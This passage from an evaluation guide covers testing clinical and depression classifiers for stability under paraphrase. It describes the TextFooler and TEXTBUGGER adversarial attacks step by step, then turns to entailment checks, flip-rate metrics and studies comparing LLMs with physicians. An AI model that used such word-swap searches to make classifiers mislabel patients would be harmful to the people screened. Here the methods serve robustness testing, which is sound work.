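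Realistic variations reproduce differences between actual writers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changes the patient's gender, the style or the format of clinical vignettes while aiming to preserve the clinical content. Its style changes imitate how some patients write, including groups who tend to receive poorer care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) removes gender or makes the tone more colourful, and compares the effect on LLMs' triage recommendations with the effect on physicians'. These tests come closest to checking what matters in a clinic, which is whether two patients with the same symptoms would get the same label. The assumption that the clinical content stays the same still needs checking case by case. For example, swapping the gender in a post about low mood after giving birth would change the facts.

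In an adversarial search, a program tries many edits and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong label. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five edits on each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike or neighbouring character, and replacing the word with one close in meaning. It keeps the edit that lowers the model's confidence most. Such a search can show that a damaging rewrite exists, but not how often a patient would write one. Its success rate isn't comparable with the rate at which ordinary paraphrases change the label, because the search favours edits that change it.

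### TextFooler and its critics

The standard historical example of adversarial search is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the model's labels and confidence scores, and it begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word w from the text X in turn and measures how far the score for the predicted label Y falls:

importance of w = score of Y for X − score of Y for X without w

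Suppose a classifier gives the invented post a score of 0.82 for "signs of depression", and 0.70 when "slept" is deleted. The importance of "slept" is the drop in score, 0.12. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score. If deleting "friends" cut the score to 0.45, the other label's score would rise from 0.18 to 0.55, and the importance of "friends" would be (0.82 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.18) = 0.74. TextFooler then removes very common words, such as "the" and "none", from the ranking to protect the grammar.

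Next it replaces words, starting with the most important. This stage relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or whole texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. For each word, TextFooler goes through four steps:

1. It finds up to 50 candidate synonyms, meaning words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.7.
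2. It keeps the candidates with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each one into the text and keeps those that leave the embedding of the text close enough to the original.
4. If any candidate flips the label, it picks the one with the highest text similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word.

The first step uses embeddings built to keep synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Ordinary embeddings can place words with opposing meanings close together. Li and colleagues found that in some of them, "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst".

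TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words. When Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random instead of by importance, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from choosing important words. Human judges seemed to confirm that the rewrites kept the original meaning. They gave a sample of rewritten film reviews an average similarity score of 0.91, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

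Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, got much less favourable results by asking people about meaning instead of similarity. They argue that people call two sentences "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. So they asked ten people per sentence pair whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the threshold. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. In one case TextFooler turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", and BERT changed its label from negative to positive, which is hard to call an error because the meaning had changed too.

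Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between texts, and it rejected rewrites in which a grammar checker found new errors. Across five datasets, none of them clinical, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Ratings of how well the rewrites preserved meaning rose to 4.06 and 4.18 on two datasets and to 3.94, just under the threshold, on a third. Some of the drop in success must have come from the stricter limits also excluding valid swaps, which left the search fewer words to try. Even so, much of BERT's apparent fragility probably came from rewrites that had changed the meaning.

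Morris and colleagues report that 38% of the rewrites introduced grammatical errors, but later papers have misreported this figure. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites 38% as the share that altered the meaning, and elsewhere gives 10–15% for altered meaning and 45% for grammatical errors. Even the stricter attack makes more grammatical errors than its score suggests. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that the grammar checker misses wrong verb forms, which the attack often uses.

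### Why similarity scores fail

A similarity threshold is a poor safeguard for clinical text because opposites can score as near neighbours. Alkaeed and colleagues give the example of a patient who "has chest pain" and one who "denies chest pain". *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) measured pairs of this kind with three embedding models:

| Pair | Cosine similarity in the three models |
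|---|---|
| "Evidence of tumour" / "No evidence of tumour" | 0.80, 0.87, 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | 0.82, 0.56, 0.97 |

*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that every model tested gave higher average similarity scores to sentences paired with their negations or antonym versions than to pairs that experts had rated highly similar. The sample was too small for a useful significance test, but a model used to check whether a rewrite preserves meaning needs to score the negated and antonym pairs lower.

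These scores mainly reflect topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out, and a sentence has the same topic as its negation. They also reflect the amount of editing. Across Jin and colleagues' classification datasets, the share of words replaced explained 94% of the variation in text similarity. Jin and colleagues counted this in the score's favour, but it also means that the score measures little beyond how many words changed. Adding "no" changes one word, while a good paraphrase may change most of them, so a threshold strict enough to exclude a negated pair scoring 0.97 would also exclude many sound paraphrases.

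### Checking that each text implies the other

Alkaeed and colleagues replaced similarity with entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Entailment has to be checked in both directions, from the original to the rewrite to catch additions and from the rewrite to the original to catch omissions. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small LLMs rephrase hospital notes, then used Gemini 2.5 to compare the facts in a sample. The original notes supported 90% of the facts in Llama 3.1's rewrites, but the rewrites kept only 59% of the facts in the originals, and only 31% for notes of more than 2,000 words. "Mental Process"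 concepts were among those the models most often left out, which is a concern for psychiatric notes.

Splitting long notes into chunks of about 150 words raised the share of facts kept from 31% to 79%. But the share of supported facts fell from 90% to 87%, because the model lacked the full context.

Alkaeed and colleagues built entailment into a five-step pipeline:

1. **Source.** They took 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA, which uses US medical licensing questions, and half from DiagnosisQA.
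2. **Rewriting.** GPT-4o mini wrote ten versions of each question and left the answer options alone. The ten types were expanding abbreviations, introducing abbreviations, clinical to lay language, lay to clinical language, reordering, active to passive voice, reframing the question, changing the documentation style, changing the format, and trimming redundancy. The prompt banned changes to negation, timing, side of the body, severity, drugs, doses and numbers.
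3. **Entailment.** Three NLI models, one of them trained on clinical notes, checked each pair. A model passed a pair if it gave entailment a probability of at least 0.85 in both directions and contradiction a low one. A rewrite needed passes from two of the three models.
4. **LLM judges.** GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3 answered yes or no to whether the rewrite kept the exact clinical meaning.
5. **Clinician.** One licensed clinician reviewed the same rewrites without seeing the judges' answers, then looked again at those the judges had rejected.

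| Stage | MedQA | DiagnosisQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Passed entailment | 890 | 886 | 1,776 |
| Accepted by the LLM judges | 878 | 875 | 1,753 |
| Kept after the clinician's second look | 883 | 878 | 1,761 |

The judges and the clinician together removed only 15 of the 1,776 rewrites that had passed the entailment check. This suggests that the NLI models had already caught nearly all the bad ones, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There was only one clinician, so we can't tell whether another would have agreed. Alkaeed and colleagues also chose the 0.85 threshold based on where the LLM judges' acceptances levelled off, so the judges' later approval isn't independent support for it.

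The 224 rewrites that failed entailment never reached the clinician, and some of them may have been sound. If the NLI models tended to reject the boldest rewordings, the remaining set is too easy and will make models look more stable than they are. Unchanged questions could have the same effect. GPT-4o mini had instructions to leave a question as it was when a rewrite would be unsafe. When the software found a copy, it requested another rewrite, but only up to three times. Any remaining copy would pass every check and could never flip a label, so an evaluator using this method should delete copies before counting.

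The source also limits what carries over to mental-health posts, which leave much implied that an exam question would state. Posts also rarely have a question to reframe or an abbreviation to expand. Rewriting lay language as clinical language can also give the classifier a shortcut. Changing "nothing feels worth doing" to "I have anhedonia" keeps the facts roughly the same but names the symptom, which is much like the condition names in Huynh and Pham's data.

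### The checks applied to the invented post

The original text is: "I haven't slept properly since I lost my job. I stopped seeing my friends and nothing feels worth doing." These verdicts come from working through the logic by hand, without an NLI model.

| Rewrite | Original implies rewrite? | Rewrite implies original? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since I lost my job I haven't been sleeping properly. I've stopped seeing my friends, and nothing feels worth doing." | Yes | Yes | Keep |
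| "I haven't slept properly since I lost my job. I stopped seeing my friends and not much feels worth doing." | Yes | No | Reject: milder |
| "I lost my job last week and haven't slept properly since. I stopped seeing my friends and nothing feels worth doing." | No | Yes | Reject: adds a duration |

If nothing feels worth doing, then not much does, so the original implies the milder version. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person who finds "not much" worth doing may still enjoy something. With "last week" added, the rewrite implies the original, but the original doesn't imply the rewrite because it doesn't specify when the job ended. The addition matters clinically because the DSM-5 requires symptoms to have lasted two weeks for a major depressive episode. Checking for implication in only one direction would miss one of these errors, and a similarity score might well miss both because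 each rewrite changes only a few words.

For example, suppose three NLI models score the milder rewrite at 0.96, 0.93 and 0.91 from original to rewrite, and at 0.40, 0.88 and 0.62 in reverse. Only the second model reaches 0.85 in both directions, so the rewrite gets one vote out of three and is rejected.

### Tests where the prediction should move

Rewrites that fail these checks are still useful, because a good classifier should respond to a known change in meaning. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, organised tests of this kind into a method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing and has three types of test:

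- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as a typo or a different place name.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the prediction a known way, or at least not the opposite way. After adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, they counted a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1.
- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple texts with known labels, often built from a template.

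In a directional test, the evaluator should expect a new label only if the rewrite removes enough symptoms for a clinician to change their own label. Changing "I haven't slept properly" to "I've slept properly" removes one of the three symptoms in the invented post, so the label may rightly stay the same, but the score for "signs of depression" should not rise. The same applies to adding a negation, since "I don't feel hopeless" rules out hopelessness but gives no information about sleep.

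Minimum functionality tests are well suited to checking how a model handles negation and time. In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The systems failed 90.4% to 100% of the time, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the time. Those systems are old and none was clinical, but health records often contain similar constructions, such as "denies low mood" or "depressed in 2019, well since". An evaluator can turn these into templates and generate hundreds of test cases.

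Invariance tests and directional tests don't require correct labels, so a hospital can run them on its own unlabelled notes. It should run both, because a classifier that gives the same output for every note passes every invariance test.

### When the wording is evidence

Morris and colleagues mention an exception to the rule that texts with the same meaning should get the same label. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The exception partly applies to mental-health text, because a clinician may draw conclusions from how a person says something as well as from what they report.

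The most obvious way a rewrite can change meaning is by changing intensity. "Exhausted" and "tired" may be near-synonyms, but they can mark different levels of severity, and an LLM asked to tidy a post may replace the stronger word with a weaker one. Changes to hedging are harder to catch. An NLI model might judge "I'm fine, I guess" and "I'm fine" equivalent because they make almost the same claim, but a clinician would want to follow up on the "I guess".

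Paraphrasing slang can add a false warning sign or remove a real one. "I'm dead" online usually means that something was funny, and a literal paraphrase would make it sound like a warning sign. "Unalive" is a common way to refer to suicide without triggering a platform's filters, and a rewriter that doesn't recognise it could remove the most important fact in the post. Sarcasm can also be lost. "Great, another night staring at the ceiling" describes insomnia, but a paraphrase that reads "great" literally reverses the mood.

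*The MedPerturb Dataset* treats tone as separate from clinical content. This assumption is reasonable for a vignette about chest pain but doubtful for a post about depression, where removing swearing may also remove a sign of irritability. An evaluator can still test tone, but should report tone rewrites separately from plain paraphrases and not assume that every changed label is a mistake.

At least two clinicians should do the final check on each rewrite, working independently so that the evaluator can calculate kappa. Morris and colleagues' experience suggests that clinicians would answer too leniently if asked whether two posts are "similar". It is safer to ask whether they would mark the same symptoms, severity and urgency in both posts, and to exclude the rewrite from the flip rate if they disagree.

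## Measuring how often predictions change

An evaluator can run the classifier on each original post and all its checked rewrites, then compare the labels. Evaluators commonly use four measures for this comparison, which can give very different impressions of the same model.

### The four measures

The accuracy drop compares two averages:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the variants

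It requires correct labels, and it describes the test set as a whole, so it doesn't show how many individual posts changed label.

The attack success rate belongs to adversarial searches such as TextFooler, and counts only posts that the model labelled correctly to begin with:

attack success rate = posts the search turned from right to wrong / posts labelled correctly at first

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 87%. The success rate depends on how many edits the search may try, so two rates are comparable only if the searches had the same limits.

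The flip rate works post by post. For a post p with n variants, it is

flip rate(p) = (1/n) × Σ 1[label of variant ≠ label of p]

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Alkaeed and colleagues call this quantity meaning-preserving variation sensitivity, or MVS. The flip rate for a test set is the average over posts, which gives each post equal weight even if the checks rejected more of its variants. If a prompted LLM returns no valid label for a variant, the evaluator should count that as a flip and also report the number of such cases separately.

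Worst-case instability, also from Alkaeed and colleagues, asks whether any rewording changes whether the model is right. Let s be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Then

instability(p) = highest s − lowest s, over the original and all its variants

A post's instability is 1 if the model is right on some versions of the post and wrong on others, and 0 if it is always right or always wrong. The average over posts is the share of posts on which the wording affects whether the answer is correct. With two labels, every flip changes correctness, so this is the share of posts with at least one flip. With more labels, a model can switch from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate but not the instability.

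Worst-case instability also grows with the number of variants. If each variant had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, 10% of posts would change label with one variant, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% would change at least once with ten. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the evaluator states how many variants each post had.

### Ten variants each for four posts

Suppose a classifier labels four invented posts and ten variants of each. Post A is the post about losing a job.

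| Post | True label | Label on the original | Variants labelled "signs" / "no signs" | Flip rate | Variants labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signs | Signs | 7 / 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| B | No signs | Signs | 7 / 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | Signs | Signs | 10 / 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | No signs | No signs | 0 / 10 | 0 | 10 |

The classifier is right on 75% of both the originals (three of four) and the variants (30 of 40), so its accuracy doesn't drop. Yet it gives six variants a different label from their originals. Three changes on post A make a correct label wrong, and three on post B make a wrong label correct, so they cancel out in the accuracy score.

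The flip rate is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.15. Worst-case instability is 2/4 = 50%, because posts A and B each have both right and wrong answers. If an attacker could choose among the ten variants, the attack success rate would be 1/3, because A is the only one of the three correctly labelled posts that the attacker could cause the model to mislabel.

Evaluators should also report which way the labels changed. Here all six flips went from "signs" to "no signs", so the share of texts flagged fell from 75% to 60%. Accuracy stayed the same, but a clinic would notice the change in its workload, and the writer of post A might miss out on help.

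### Separating wording from chance

An LLM that samples its output can label the same post differently on two runs. Suppose it labels a post "signs of depression" on 90% of runs, however the post is worded. One run on the original and one on a variant will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the measured flip rate would be 18% even though the wording has no effect.

As a control, the evaluator runs the unaltered post repeatedly to measure how often the prediction changes without any change in wording. If each post has ten variants, the evaluator runs the original eleven times and calculates the flip rate as if the first run were the original and the other ten were variants. If the real variants flip 25% of the time and the repeated runs flip 18%, wording accounts for only about seven percentage points.

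Subtracting the two rates fails for posts on which the model is evenly split. If the model labels the original post "signs" on half its runs, a run on any rewrite will disagree with a run on the original 50% of the time. The difference between the rates is therefore zero even when the rewrite makes the model give the same label every time. Comparing the majority label from several runs of each text avoids much of this problem and reduces noise. In the 90% example, a majority vote over three runs gives "signs" 97.2% of the time, and two such votes disagree only 5.4% of the time.

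*Sense and Sensitivity*, which compared LLMs with physicians on triage, used a majority vote over three runs. Four of its five models sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which rarely produces an unlikely token. The fifth, DeepSeek-R1-32B, always used the most likely token, so repeating its runs would have added little. Instead of sampling, Alkaeed and colleagues took whichever of the five answer letters each model assigned the highest probability, so a repeated question gets the same answer.

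A fine-tuned encoder also gives a post the same label every time, but two copies trained with different random seeds may disagree. An evaluator should therefore run the stability test on several copies before attributing a difference to the type of model.

### Why intervals must resample posts

Ten variants of one post provide much less information than single variants of ten posts. The prediction may change for many variants of a post close to the boundary between labels, but for no variants of a post that describes severe symptoms in every sentence. A confidence interval that treats all variants as independent will be too narrow.

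In Alkaeed and colleagues' results for LLaMA3.1-8B on the DiagnosisQA questions, the average flip rate was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between questions. With about 99 questions, the standard error is 0.16 / √99 = 0.016, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.10. Treating the 878 variants as independent would give an interval only about half as wide, from 0.05 to 0.09. The 878 variants estimate this flip rate about as precisely as roughly 250 independent ones would.

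A bootstrap produces the same kind of interval without a formula:

1. Draw posts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many posts as the original set.
2. Include every variant and every repeated run of each post drawn.
3. Calculate the average flip rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same draws for both and calculate the difference between them on each draw. If some users wrote several posts, the evaluator should draw users rather than individual posts.

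The standard deviation also shows how many posts a test needs. It was around 0.2 for most of Alkaeed and colleagues' models. At that value, a test needs about 170 posts for an interval of plus or minus three percentage points. At 0.27, the highest value they found, it needs about 310. Adding posts narrows the interval much more than writing more variants of the same posts.

### Sixteen small models on medical questions

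Alkaeed and colleagues ran their 1,761 checked rewrites through 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and published the results in May 2026. Seven models were general-purpose and nine had further medical training. The figures are only an indirect guide to how a depression classifier would behave. In the table, "worst case" means worst-case instability.

| Model | DiagnosisQA accuracy | Flip rate | Worst case | MedQA accuracy | Flip rate | Worst case |
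|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 | 0.13 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.64 | 0.13 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.17 | 36% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 25% | 0.54 | 0.13 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.11 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.07 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.16 | 28% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 27% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 20% | 0.66 | 0.12 | 26% |
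| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.10 | 28% | 0.56 | 0.12 | 32% |
| **Medical** | | | | | | |
| MedQwen2.5-1.5B | 0.42 | 0.14 | 26% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 20% |
| MedQwen2.5-3B | 0.64 | 0.13 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.17 | 36% |
| MedLLaMA3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.10 | 30% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 32% |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.14 | 34% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 28% |
| MedQwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.10 | 30% | 0.52 | 0.13 | 32% |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.16 | 30% |
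| MedLLaMA3-8B | 0.69 | 0.09 | 24% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 29% |
| MediChat-LLaMA3-8B | 0.59 | 0.11 | 23% | 0.44 | 0.16 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 0.77 | 0.09 | 18% | 0.72 | 0.15 | 37% |

Averaged over the models, about 11% of rewrites changed the answer on DiagnosisQA and 14% on MedQA, the harder set. The worst-case figures are two to three times as high for most models, and would be higher still if flips were spread evenly across questions. With a flip rate of 0.07 and about nine variants per question, independent flips would affect 47% of questions at least once, but only 20% of LLaMA3.1-8B's DiagnosisQA questions had a change in correctness. The 20% excludes flips between two wrong answers, but the wide spread between questions also indicates that a minority of questions produced most of the flips. An evaluator who finds the same pattern in a depression classifier should read the posts that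 flip most often, because they may share a feature.

The MedQA column also shows that ranking models by worst-case instability alone can mislead. The least accurate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the best score, 15%. It answered only 29% of the questions correctly, when guessing among five options would get about 20%, so it had few correct answers to lose. The most accurate model on that set, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, had the worst score, 37%.

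Some rewrites caused far more flips than others, and reframing the question was consistently among the most disruptive. Changing clinical language to lay language also caused many flips, particularly on MedQA. Expanding or introducing abbreviations and switching from active to passive voice caused fewer. The lay-language result matters most for mental-health text because patients rarely describe themselves in clinical terms.

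### Models and physicians on the same triage cases

A flip rate of 10% is hard to judge without knowing how often clinicians would change their own answers. *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) makes this comparison most directly. It drew 1,954 cases from four sources: health questions on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, messages from cancer patients, short clinical scenarios, and exam-style vignettes that included many skin conditions. The cases and their altered versions totaled 6,232 texts. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience made 7,356 annotations on a subset of 671 cases.

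For each text, the physicians and five LLMs answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The correct answer was the one that most of the three physicians gave for the original text. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

GPT-4o wrote four kinds of altered version. Two swapped or removed gender, after software had excluded cases with sex-specific content such as pregnancy. The other two changed the patient's tone, with "colourful" versions adding words such as "really" and "uncertain" versions adding hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". GPT-4o changed the tone only in the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages.

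On the original texts, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, while individual physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B scored 89.9%, Llama-3.3-70B 89.7%, DeepSeek-R1-32B 78.1% and MedGemma-27B 74.2%. Most of the LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the altered wording often made this worse.

An altered text might differ clinically from the original, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on those cases. The last two columns are averages calculated from the study's detailed results.

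| | Home care | Visit | Test or referral | Overall | Gender changes | Tone changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 | −3.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 | −10.4 | −15.5 |
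| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 | −14.9 | −13.6 |

The study's summary lists DeepSeek's change on visits as −12.5, but its detailed results for the four kinds of alteration average −22.5. The −12.5 is probably a misprint, because only −22.5 fits the stated overall change of −14.2.

Two of the smallest average changes in the table understate how unstable the models were, because gains and losses cancelled out. MedGemma's accuracy on visits fell by 5.5 points when GPT-4o removed the patient's gender, but gains of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the other alterations brought the average change to −0.2. DeepSeek's average change of −0.7 on home care includes a fall of 6.0 and a rise of 4.3.

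In one case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch. After GPT-4o added hedges such as "might" and "possibly" to the message, all five LLMs switched from recommending no test to recommending one. In another, a cancer patient reported difficulty swallowing. The altered message said "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, and four of the five LLMs stopped recommending both a visit and a test. In both cases, the physicians' majority answers were the same for the original and altered messages. The second error is more dangerous because a patient who plays down a symptom may need care just as much as one who doesn't.

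#### How steady the physicians were

The physicians' +0.8 is not a fair measure of their stability, because the researchers selected these cases for having no change in the physicians' majority. Before this selection, the majority changed in 9.4% to 26.5% of cases, depending on the question and the alteration. These percentages are effectively flip rates for panels of three physicians. They can't be compared directly with the LLMs' results, because they include ordinary disagreement between the different physicians who judged the two versions of a case, and because the study reports the LLMs' results as accuracy.

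The unfiltered results are biased in the opposite direction, because each physician's vote on an original text helped decide the correct answer for that text. This raises the physicians' starting score and makes any later fall look larger. On the Reddit posts, the source most like mental-health forum text, physicians' accuracy fell from 88.1% to between 83.1% and 85.2%, depending on the alteration, while GPT-4o's fell from 89.9% to between 79.8% and 84.5%. GPT-4o was therefore probably less stable than the physicians, but by less than the gap between −3.6 and +0.8.

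The large drops for DeepSeek and Qwen need another control. DeepSeek lost 21 to 24 points on visits under all four alterations, even though swapping "he" for "she" is very different from adding hedges. GPT-4o produced every altered text, while the baseline texts came straight from the source datasets, so something common to the rewriting or to the runs on altered texts may have contributed. One way to test this would be to have GPT-4o reproduce each case without changing gender or tone, then run the models on the copies.

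The results show that a model can be accurate on clean text and still be unstable. Qwen started within a point of the physicians and lost 13.0 points, while MedGemma started 16 points behind them and lost 1.3. All five models were old by September 2026, so the results don't show how current ones would perform.

### Why another study found models robust

In a February 2026 study, Joshi and colleagues concluded that LLMs are notably robust to common errors in health text. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical text. All three models judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers added typos, swapped in homophones or deleted words in the 1,000 texts of each test set, at three levels of severity.

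They counted a score as "stable" if it fell by less than 5% of its original value, and as "catastrophic" if it fell below half. Of 270 scores, 38 rose, 113 were stable, 104 fell further and 15 were catastrophic. So 56% were stable or better. These scores are not 270 separate tests, because the total counts accuracy, precision, recall and F1 separately for the same outputs. There were 72 combinations of model, task, type of damage and severity:

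| Damage | Improved | Stable | Fell by more than 5% | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The models were fairly robust to typos and homophones, but deleting words lowered scores by more than 5% in 16 of 24 combinations, as might be expected when information is missing.

These findings look so different from those of Alkaeed and colleagues mainly because Joshi and colleagues measured changes in overall scores, which can hide changes in individual predictions. Suppose damage to 1,000 texts turns 100 right answers wrong and 70 wrong answers right. If accuracy started at 80%, it falls to 77%. The model counts as stable under the 5% rule, even though it changed its answer on at least 17% of the texts.

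Joshi and colleagues describe a case in which damaging the text improved an LLM's score. The LLM classified an abstract on gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm", but the correct label in the dataset was "digestive system disease". When typos or other damage altered words such as "carcinoma", the LLM switched to the expected label. The score rose because the text had lost its clearest evidence of cancer, so the improvement is little evidence that the model understood the text. The case also suggests that the dataset should have allowed both labels.

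The 5% rule also explains much of the apparent conflict with *Sense and Sensitivity*. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points from a matched baseline of about 94.5%, a relative fall of 3.8%. Joshi and colleagues would have classed that as stable, along with the overall results for Llama and MedGemma, and only DeepSeek and Qwen would have failed. The remaining difference may come from the edits, because a hedge can make a symptom sound less serious, while a misspelling such as "diabtes" still refers to diabetes.

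### Changing the instructions

Neither Alkaeed and colleagues nor *Sense and Sensitivity* tested whether predictions change when a developer rewords a prompted LLM's instructions but leaves the post alone, as each used one standard set of instructions. The triage prompt also called for all three decisions in a single response, so one misreading could affect all three, and the three columns of results are not independent evidence.

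Alkaeed and colleagues cite two studies of how phrasing affects LLMs on clinical tasks. By their account, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested versions of Llama 2 on 2,400 hospital cases and found that performance varied by 8% to 50% with phrasing and by 5% to 18% with the order of the information. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs given the same clinical evidence could produce contradictory answers depending on whether the question was framed positively or negatively. Alkaeed and colleagues misreported figures from Morris and colleagues' work, so the percentages they attribute to Hager and colleagues are better treated as a sign that phrasing matters than as precise estimates.

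For a depression classifier, two sets of instructions are equivalent only if a clinician would apply the same standard under both. "Does this post show signs of depression?" and "Could this writer be depressed?" set different standards, because a clinician could answer yes to the second on much weaker evidence. An LLM that flags more posts under the second question is following its instructions. Fairer tests would list the two labels in the opposite order, or replace "Label this post" with "Choose a label for this post".

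Rewording the instructions affects every post at once, often in the same direction, so testing more posts doesn't compensate for testing few versions of the instructions. With 200 posts and five versions, the evaluator has only five observations of how instructions affect the results. Reporting the lowest and highest F1, along with the flip rate for each pair of versions, is better than reporting one average with a narrow interval.

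### Depression and suicide-risk classifiers

Few studies have tested a classifier of depression or suicide risk on clinically checked rewrites. Alkaeed and colleagues used medical questions, and *Sense and Sensitivity* used triage. Joshi and colleagues' closest task to mental health was classifying the sentiment of tweets. The flip rates in this section therefore can't serve as typical values for mental-health screening.

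The evidence on encoders is especially limited because BlueBERT was the only one in these three studies. Its scores never rose or collapsed, but 20 of 36 fell by more than 5% on the tweets, versus 8 of 36 on the medical abstracts. Tweets are short, so damaging a few words removes a larger share of the evidence, and the same may be true of short forum posts. Huynh and Pham's test, which deleted condition names from posts, is more relevant to mental health, but the deletions removed information, so the test did not measure a flip rate.

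An evaluator who needs to know how often a particular classifier's predictions change will have to measure it. One of the public depression datasets could supply enough posts, but clinicians would have to check the rewrites. Ten variants of each of 170 posts would give them 1,700 rewrites to check, so five variants per post may be a better use of their time.

### Making predictions steadier

Developers can try to train a model to depend less on exact wording. In adversarial training, they add altered texts to the training data with the original labels, so that the model learns to give both versions the same answer. Masking hides selected words, such as the names of conditions, during training so that the model has to rely on the rest of the post.

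Either method can lower the flip rate by making the model less sensitive to everything, including real changes in symptoms. The risk is greatest when nobody has checked the altered texts. If an altered post uses the milder "not much feels worth doing" but keeps the original's severity label, the model learns to ignore a difference that a clinician would notice. A fair evaluation uses new posts and at least one kind of edit absent from training, and includes F1 and directional test results.

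Further training on medical text did not significantly reduce how often models changed their answers. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven medical models with general-purpose models of the same family and size on both sets of questions. The flip rate differed significantly in only one of the 14 comparisons, where the medical model MedQwen2.5-7B changed its answer on MedQA 5.2 percentage points more often than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.02). With 14 comparisons, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

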